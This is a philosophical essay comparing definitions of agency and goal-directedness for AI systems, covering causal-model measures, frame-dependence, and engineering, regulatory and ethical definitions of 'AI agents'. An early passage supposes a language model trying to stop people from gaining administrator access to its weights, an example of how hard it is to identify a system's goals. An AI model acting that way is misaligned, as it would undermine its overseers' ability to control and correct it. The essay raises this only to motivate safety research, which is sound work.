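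But MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, and reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That's true, but only in the sense that none of them provides evidence of a goal, which is what most people would say about a stone.

The black hole case is a little harder because the score depends on what the model records. If it records only that the mouse falls in, every policy does equally well and the score is again 0. If it also records which side the mouse was on beforehand, a mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 for wanting to be on the left. Both scores seem reasonable because they answer different questions. These cases are therefore weak intuitive counterexamples to the measure.

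The complaints about use are more serious. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These goals may predict the same behaviour in the grid but different behaviour in a grocery shop. They compare the mouse to a language model that might be trying to stop people from gaining administrator access to its weights. A safety team would need to know exactly what such a model was trying to protect, because that determines what else it would do.

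MacDermott and colleagues also add a second mouse. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To do so, it must consider how the first mouse reasons, which may depend on how the first mouse thinks the second one reasons. The methods they consider for such problems need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Their example is harder than necessary because each mouse observes a choice that the other is making at the same moment, which puts a loop in the graph. Letting each mouse see only the other's previous move would remove the loop, but the computation would still grow exponentially, and they warn that their calculation may be intractable for large problems. This is a strong objection to applying the measure to AI systems that deal with people and with one another.

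The alternative is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly, but the experiment supports this only weakly. It shows only that those particular programs failed, and it is doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all.

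They deny that any measure of goal-directedness is objective, but accept that such measures may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Their main conclusion therefore counts against the view that the score reveals a hidden property of the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues don't need that view, since they present the score as evidence relative to a choice of variables.

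### Four conditions and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without adopting a frame of reference, a set of choices that the system doesn't settle. They take their conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, but treat adaptivity as a fourth condition alongside individuality, being the source of one's actions, and having goals or norms.

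Individuality depends on where we draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Similarly, we could take a learning program to include its whole neural network and random number generator, or only the last few layers. The best policy may depend on which we choose.

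But several boundaries can be possible without being equally good. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that a bacterium makes its own boundary, and a line through the middle of the cell would be little help in predicting what the bacterium does next. Even Bohr's stick supports only a weak conclusion, because how the person uses it is a fact about the person.

To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, we need a causal model, and someone has to choose its variables. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct, the decision lies in the blueprint and the goal is a correct reading. If the blueprint is left out, the decision appears to lie in the thermometer. The goal appears to be a certain kind of thermometer if the model omits whether the reading is correct. These descriptions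 are compatible because they describe the same design in different detail. The mouse example is better evidence for Abel and colleagues, because the mouse is an agent in one graph and not in another, so the choice of variables changes whether the model contains an agent.

Which goals a system has depends on what we count as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for short descriptions. Orseau and colleagues' thermostat example shows how much can depend on that principle.

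Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The disagreement about the frozen network is over whether any change in output counts as adapting, or whether the rule that produces the output must change. The network's policy gives different responses to different inputs but always the same response to the same input, so it is adaptive only by the first standard.

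Abel and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Both descriptions are equally correct, but someone who wants to know when she will reach Paris needs her speed relative to the track. Abel and colleagues also have no equivalent for agency of the rules physicists use to convert measurements from one frame to another, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet defined a frame exactly or proved their claim.

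### Does frame-dependence undermine both standards?

If Abel and colleagues are right, frame-dependence is mainly a problem for the standard of fit with intuition. Someone who feels sure that a thermostat isn't an agent usually hasn't said whether they are including its designer, or what would count as adapting, so their intuition may not contradict a definition that counts the thermostat and its designer together as an agent. To use the thermostat as a counterexample, a critic would have to show that the intuition and the definition apply to the same thing in the same frame.

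Fit with intuition could still serve as a standard if it were applied more carefully. An experimenter could tell one group only about the thermostat and say that someone has turned the heater into a cooler, tell another group about the designers as well, and ask both whether the thermostat is acting. If people agreed much more once they knew what to include, some of the apparent conflict between intuitions would come from people using different frames. If they still disagreed, frames would not be the main source of the disagreement.

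Usefulness is a better standard here, because our purpose often determines the frame. An engineer planning a training run should include the training process, and a customer with a robot in the house should leave it out. Abel and colleagues similarly propose choosing frames by how well they help us predict or explain.

But frame-dependence does affect this standard. A researcher who chose the variables after seeing the scores could make the same system look strongly goal-directed or hardly goal-directed at all. Two teams that chose different variables couldn't sensibly compare their numbers. To prevent both problems, researchers have to agree on the purpose and the variables before they measure anything. They can then test their choice against something that doesn't depend on the frame, such as where the robot goes when somebody puts the lamp upstairs and the cheese in the kitchen. A model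 that predicts the wrong room is a bad model for that purpose.

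## Software sold as agents: definitions for engineers, regulators and ethicists

Companies now sell language models that can use tools as "AI agents". Suppose an office worker asks such an assistant to move a meeting to a time that suits four people. It reads two of their calendars, emails the other two, waits for their replies and changes the booking. If somebody can't come on Thursday, it tries Friday. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and once the job is done the assistant does nothing until somebody writes to it again.

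Whether software sold as an agent really is one matters to engineers, regulators and ethicists for different reasons. Engineers need to know how to build and test it, and regulators need to know what duties to impose on the companies that sell it. Ethicists want to know whether anyone could wrong the software itself.

### A payroll program

In the 1990s, colleagues often told researchers working on autonomous agents that agents sounded just like computer programs. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions of an agent and repeatedly asked whether they covered a payroll program. Russell and Norvig's definition covers it, along with every other program, if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting. A definition from IBM required "some degree of independence", which might cover a payroll program that started itself on a certain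 day of the month. Another definition required action in the real world, which excluded all software.

Franklin and Graesser proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions must also affect what it senses later. The agenda can come from a designer. A payroll program normally doesn't qualify, because its output doesn't affect its later input and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spelling checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might be an agent.

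Franklin and Graesser accept that their definition includes thermostats and bacteria, and quote Russell and Norvig's remark that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysis. They concede that the class is too large to be useful and suggest narrowing it with further properties, as mathematicians first define topological spaces and then study the compact ones. A thermostat is then an agent but not a learning agent or a mobile agent. This handles odd cases well, since nobody has to add a condition to the definition just to exclude them.

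The payroll program is harder to exclude than they suggest. Suppose it runs continuously, checks the company's bank balance before paying wages, and pays them from the same account. This month's payments then affect the balance it reads next month, so the program seems to meet every condition. But the requirement that actions affect later input still marks a difference that matters to engineers. Engineers can test an ordinary payroll program on a list of inputs with known answers. To test the meeting assistant, they also have to simulate the people who reply to its emails, because one badly worded message can change the rest of the exchange.

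On this definition, the assistant is an agent while it arranges the meeting. Afterwards it becomes inactive, as the payroll program does, and is no longer an agent. Franklin and Graesser would probably accept this change, since they say that a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in the dark.

### Attempts to raise the threshold

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, describes two papers from the same AI conference. One used "agents" for language models that work together on medical decisions, and the other for programs that learn by trial and error to play hide and seek. A test designed for one kind of agent may tell us little about the other. Bent therefore proposes three minimum requirements:

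- Effect on the environment: the system's actions change its surroundings in a meaningful, lasting and observable way.
- Goals: it pursues objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts to circumstances.
- Awareness of state: it maintains a representation of its surroundings that influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

A system that meets all three is then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent. Bent rates its coherence and autonomy as intermediate because it stores a map and can return to its charger, but considers learning its weakest dimension because it can't improve with experience.

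Bent excludes simple chatbots and static expert systems, which apply rules that specialists wrote in advance. Expert systems are excluded partly because they can't learn, but learning isn't among the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't learn either. Many expert systems would fail the requirements anyway because they only give advice. But if one controlled the valves of a chemical plant, tracked the plant's state and planned several steps ahead, the only remaining objection would be that it can't learn.

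Bent calls language models with tools an "edge case", and whether they count as agents depends on how engineers have built them. The meeting assistant changes a calendar and works in several steps. But if it forgets everything at the end of a conversation, it is unclear whether it meets the third requirement, because it retains information between emails but not between conversations, and either could count as an interaction. An engineer would have to test its ability to finish a long task in both cases.

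Bent also asks test designers to state which dimensions they measure. This could prevent much confusion, and it would work equally well without a minimum threshold.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a different threshold, requiring a system to judge whether and when to act. The threshold comes from a theory of always-on personal assistants, and no experiments have tested it yet. Such an assistant might detect a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and signs that the user hasn't moved for hours. It could still be a nuisance if it interrupted the user each time.

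On this theory, an agent needs five things: lasting commitments, perception of its situation, a judgement of how much the situation matters, selection among permitted actions, and revision in light of results. Each feature scores 1 if fully present, ½ if partial and 0 if absent. A system that scores 0 on any feature isn't an agent, whatever its other scores.

Ferreira gives a thermostat 0 for judging how much the situation matters, because it only compares the temperature with a fixed number. A chatbot without lasting memory also gets 0, because it evaluates each message using only the current conversation. An assistant with memory and tools gets ½, partly because it considers what an action would cause before taking it. The chatbot and the assistant have identical scores on everything else. Across the nine features that all kinds of agency share, the chatbot totals 3, or 33%, and the assistant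 totals 3.5, or 39%, which is enough to make the assistant an agent.

A lot depends here on half a point. Ferreira says that a chatbot's evaluations don't predict effects beyond the conversation, but a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison appears to consider what somebody might do with the answer. The rule about memory is also difficult to apply. Information that a system keeps can count towards the score, but text that it only retrieves into its input can't. Many assistants save notes and later add them to the model's input. Whether those notes count depends on whether we treat them as part of the system, which is the kind of boundary choice that Abel and colleagues described. Ferreira recognises that one borderline score can decide the result and recommends marking such cases.

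Ferreira excludes the thermostat for a reason connected to the theory's purpose, and Kagan and colleagues had trouble finding such a reason. But the assistant that passes the threshold still acts only when somebody prompts it, and it scores 0 for deciding whether and when to act. A company that wants to know whether its product will interrupt people at the right moment should look at those scores rather than the label "agent".

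In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) start from Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency, which is based on adaptation. Their "functional agency" requires a system to choose actions that further an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first condition. Miehling and colleagues give a language model a modest rating on all three, counting its adjustments to the conversation as adaptation. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count a network with fixed weights as an agent, so people who start from the same definition can still disagree about the same product.

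Miehling and colleagues rate a language model's grasp of outcomes below that of a self-driving car. They say the model has only learned which responses tend to go with which prompts, whereas the car predicts what steering and braking will do. This rating may be too low for a language model with tools. An assistant that changes one line of a program, runs it again and compares the results is observing the effects of its own action. Miehling and colleagues could accept this, because they argue that models, tools and people together can have abilities that the model lacks alone.

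### What a wrong classification costs a regulator

Suppose a law required every company that sells an AI agent to log the agent's actions and name someone who can shut it down. If the law used Russell and Norvig's definition, it would cover thermostats and spam filters. Their makers would have to keep logs that nobody needs, and inspectors would have less time for AI assistants with access to bank accounts.

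A definition that is too narrow creates a different problem, because companies can change their products to avoid it. If the law counted software as an agent only when its memory lasted between conversations, a company could delete the memory after each one and leave the assistant's access to bank accounts in place. The law would then miss a product that can do almost as much damage as before. A regulator therefore needs to define agents by a feature that companies can't easily remove without also removing the danger. The power to make payments meets this requirement better than memory does, at least for a law about financial losses.

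Intuition is little help in deciding what this law should cover. Logging a thermostat's actions would prevent very little harm. That is a better reason to leave it out than the intuition, which most people may share, that it isn't an agent. If the thermostat controlled the temperature of a vaccine store, a log might be worth having.

Existing rules often don't depend on whether a system is an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the European Union's AI Act and a framework from the US standards agency NIST both classify AI systems by risk and match the safeguards to it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines an "AI system" but not an "agent", so an inspector can apply it to the meeting assistant without deciding whether the assistant is an agent.

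Some definitions do come from work on governance. Shavit and colleagues (2023, quoted by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) describe agentic systems as ones whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The meeting assistant fits this definition, since nobody wrote down which emails it should send. Like Filan's approach to optimisers, the definition would exclude a program that breaks into servers by following a fixed script. It therefore suits a law about behaviour that designers can't foresee better than a law against break-ins.

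### Grades instead of a line

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science, then grade systems on four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) rather than simply sorting them into agents and non-agents. They still exclude anything that has no goal or cannot influence its environment. They worry that applying one standard to very different agents would burden harmless products or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight.

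Their autonomy scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation. At level 0, a system can do only what the person in charge dictates. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but relies on that person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. A meeting assistant that asks for approval before changing a booking might be at level 3. If its owner turned off the approval step, it would move up the scale, even though the model was the same.

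Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign these levels, where a higher number means a greater potential impact:

| Ability to change the environment | Simulated environment | Real world, but only through people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only observe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
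| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The table helps explain why the same model can need different rules in different products. A model that advises people on trades affects the market only through them, but if it can place the trades itself, its mistakes take effect before anyone can stop them.

But the second product is hard to place in any column. Buying shares isn't a simulation that can be reset, needs no human intermediary, and doesn't involve handling physical objects. The same problem arises when the meeting assistant changes a real calendar. Much of what companies sell as agents acts directly on real accounts, files and websites, so the scheme needs either another column or a broader meaning of "physical". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels only as rough guidance and expect others to refine them.

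Goal complexity is harder to measure. The scale runs from a single goal a system pursues directly to goals it generates for itself without a fixed limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several measures, including the number of steps a task takes and the length of the shortest description of the goal. These can give opposite results. "Win at Go" has a short description even with the rules attached, but winning takes many moves, each with a huge number of alternatives. Copying 10,000 addresses takes many steps but very little planning. A regulator would have to choose a measure before asking a company to report its product's level.

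A thermostat probably rates above the minimum in this scheme, because it pursues one simple goal and affects the temperature of a room. This does no harm, since a regulator can attach duties only to the higher levels. Over-inclusion would be a much bigger problem in a law with a single definition.

A law that rates a system's autonomy and efficacy separately can set different cutoffs for different duties. A system with little autonomy and great efficacy might need strict limits on who can give it instructions, while one with great autonomy and little efficacy might need only regular checks on what it has been doing. A single verdict about agency couldn't distinguish these cases. An inspector would still have to decide whether a company must keep a log, and a company just above the cutoff will argue that its product belongs below it.

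Regulators also need to know on whose behalf a system acts. Franklin and Graesser noted that "agent" can mean either something that acts or someone who acts for another person with permission. Lawyers use the second sense when they say that an estate agent acts for a seller. Ferreira makes this sense central by calling a system's authorisation a "mandate", which the person who gave it can revoke. A self-driving car whose owner chooses the destination has a mandate, so on Ferreira's account it is a delegated agent, however well it drives on its own. While the mandate lasts, the person who gave it is responsible. If there is no mandate, the system's owner is responsible.

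Someone with a ruined meeting or an empty bank account has more reason to care about this distinction than about whether the assistant has goals of its own. But the distinction doesn't settle who should pay. The user may have authorised the assistant to book one flight, and the company that built it may have failed to stop it from booking twenty.

### Agency as a reason for moral concern

Ethicists use "agency" when discussing two separate issues. One is whether something can be responsible for what it does. The other is whether it has moral standing, meaning it matters for its own sake and others can wrong it. A baby, for example, has moral standing but isn't responsible for breaking a vase.

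*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have moral standing in the near future, because they are conscious or because they have what the report calls "robust agency". The argument from robust agency is that it may be enough for moral standing, and that certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choice may be enough for robust agency and may soon exist in AI systems. The report recommends that companies begin to assess their systems because there is a real chance, though no certainty, that both claims are true.

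The report describes three increasingly demanding kinds of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also consider these states and endorse or reject them, as someone does when they want a cigarette but wish they didn't. A rational agent can assess whether it has good reasons for these states. The meeting assistant can write that it has reconsidered its plan, but it is much less clear that it has desires to reconsider.

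The argument would fail with a looser definition. If everything that meets Franklin and Graesser's definition had moral standing, we would owe something to thermostats. A company would probably qualify too, because it monitors its market, acts on it over many years and pursues its own agenda. Treating a company unfairly is usually thought wrong because it harms the owners, workers or customers. It would be strange to think that closing a company with no debts or staff wronged the company itself.

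Corporations are a problem even for views that base moral standing on a demanding kind of agency. Some philosophers think that groups can have beliefs and intentions, and a board can review a company's aims and decide that they were mistaken. If this makes the company a reflective agent, and reflective agency is enough for moral standing, then the company has moral standing. Defenders of such a view could say that only the members of the board reflect, or accept that companies have a little moral standing. They could also add the condition that a being's life can go better or worse from its own point of view.

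That last condition invites the common objection that nothing can go well or badly for a system that feels nothing. If this is right, agency without consciousness isn't enough for moral standing. People who think agency is enough can reply that frustrating someone's deepest aims may wrong them even if they never feel the loss, as when somebody breaks a promise to a person who has died. A critic will answer that the dead person was once conscious. We can't use the meeting assistant to choose between these views, because we don't know whether it has aims in the relevant sense.

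Several writers on AI agents have since avoided any claim about this. Bent uses the new word "agenticness" for agent-like features of software and keeps "agency" for the ability to act intentionally and meaningfully within a social or moral framework. Miehling and colleagues say that functional agency concerns what a system does, not what it experiences, and that it requires freedom to choose means but not ends. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have humanlike mental states. So a buyer can't infer from any of these definitions that a product has moral standing. But the definitions don't refute the argument of Long, Sebo and colleagues, since a product that meets an engineer's definition might also have robust agency.

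Intuitions carry more weight for ethicists than for regulators. Nobody can test a theory of moral standing by measuring how well it predicts behaviour, so ethicists rely heavily on considered judgements about cases. The relevant judgement is whether we could wrong a thermostat, rather than whether the word "agent" sounds right for it, since someone can call a thermostat an agent and feel no guilt about throwing it away.

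### One word or several?

The table shows how the definitions classify three systems. Where a source doesn't discuss a case, the entry follows from its conditions.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot without tools or lasting memory | Meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | Doubtful, because it stops after each reply | Agent while it works on a task |
| Bent | Not an agent, because it doesn't plan | Not an agent | Edge case |
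| Ferreira | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent, if it weighs the effects of its actions |
| Miehling and colleagues | No functional agency | Some functional agency | Some functional agency |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Probably a very low grade | Graded, with influence only through people | Graded, depending on its tools and oversight |
| Long, Sebo and colleagues' robust agency | No | Disputed | Disputed |

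The case for using different words is clearest when the assistant's abilities change. Suppose its owner removes its access to email and calendars, so that it can only read and reply. An engineer no longer needs to test how it handles an inbox, and a regulator can relax some of the rules. But its moral standing, if it has any, would presumably stay the same, just as a person's does when paralysis takes away their ability to act on their surroundings.

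Suppose the owner gives the assistant back its tools but erases its memory after each conversation. Under Bent's requirements, it may stop being an agent. It can still do nearly as much harm in a single conversation, so a regulator has little reason to relax the rules. An ethicist might wonder whether a system that remembers nothing can have lasting aims of its own. A change can therefore matter greatly for one purpose and hardly at all for another, which is hard to express if everyone uses the same word.

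A shared word also makes it easy to draw conclusions about one subject from a definition designed for another. A customer who buys an "autonomous agent" may think that the software is responsible for its mistakes, and the seller may encourage this belief. Somebody else may dismiss the question of AI welfare by arguing that a thermostat is an agent too and obviously has no welfare.

New words have their own problems. Bent mentions an advocacy group that distinguishes "agenticity", the ability to achieve complex goals with little supervision, from "agentiality", the degree to which a system has authority to represent its user. The distinction is useful, and policy writers have already cited it. But readers now have to tell "agenticness", "agenticity" and "agentiality" apart, and most will need a glossary to do so. Bent also acknowledges that a field that has used "agent" loosely for fifty years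 may continue to do so.

A better argument against splitting the word is that engineers, regulators and ethicists need some of the same facts. If engineers let the assistant form long-term goals, they will have to test it differently, regulators may need to restrict it further, and ethicists will have more reason to ask about its welfare. If the three groups used unrelated terms, they might not notice that one design decision affected them all. For example, people who study moral standing could easily miss the change if an engineer reported it only as an increase in "task persistence".

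Engineers, regulators and ethicists can share information about goals, memory and planning without agreeing on a threshold for agency. In biology, Okasha likewise matched different concepts of agency to different reasons for using them. Adding a qualifier to "agent", as Franklin and Graesser do, seems the most workable compromise, because it keeps the familiar word and makes people say which kind of agent they mean. A company could describe the meeting assistant as a tool-using agent that acts only on request and can change a calendar without approval. An engineer and a regulator could both start from that description, but an ethicist would need to know much more about what happens inside the model.
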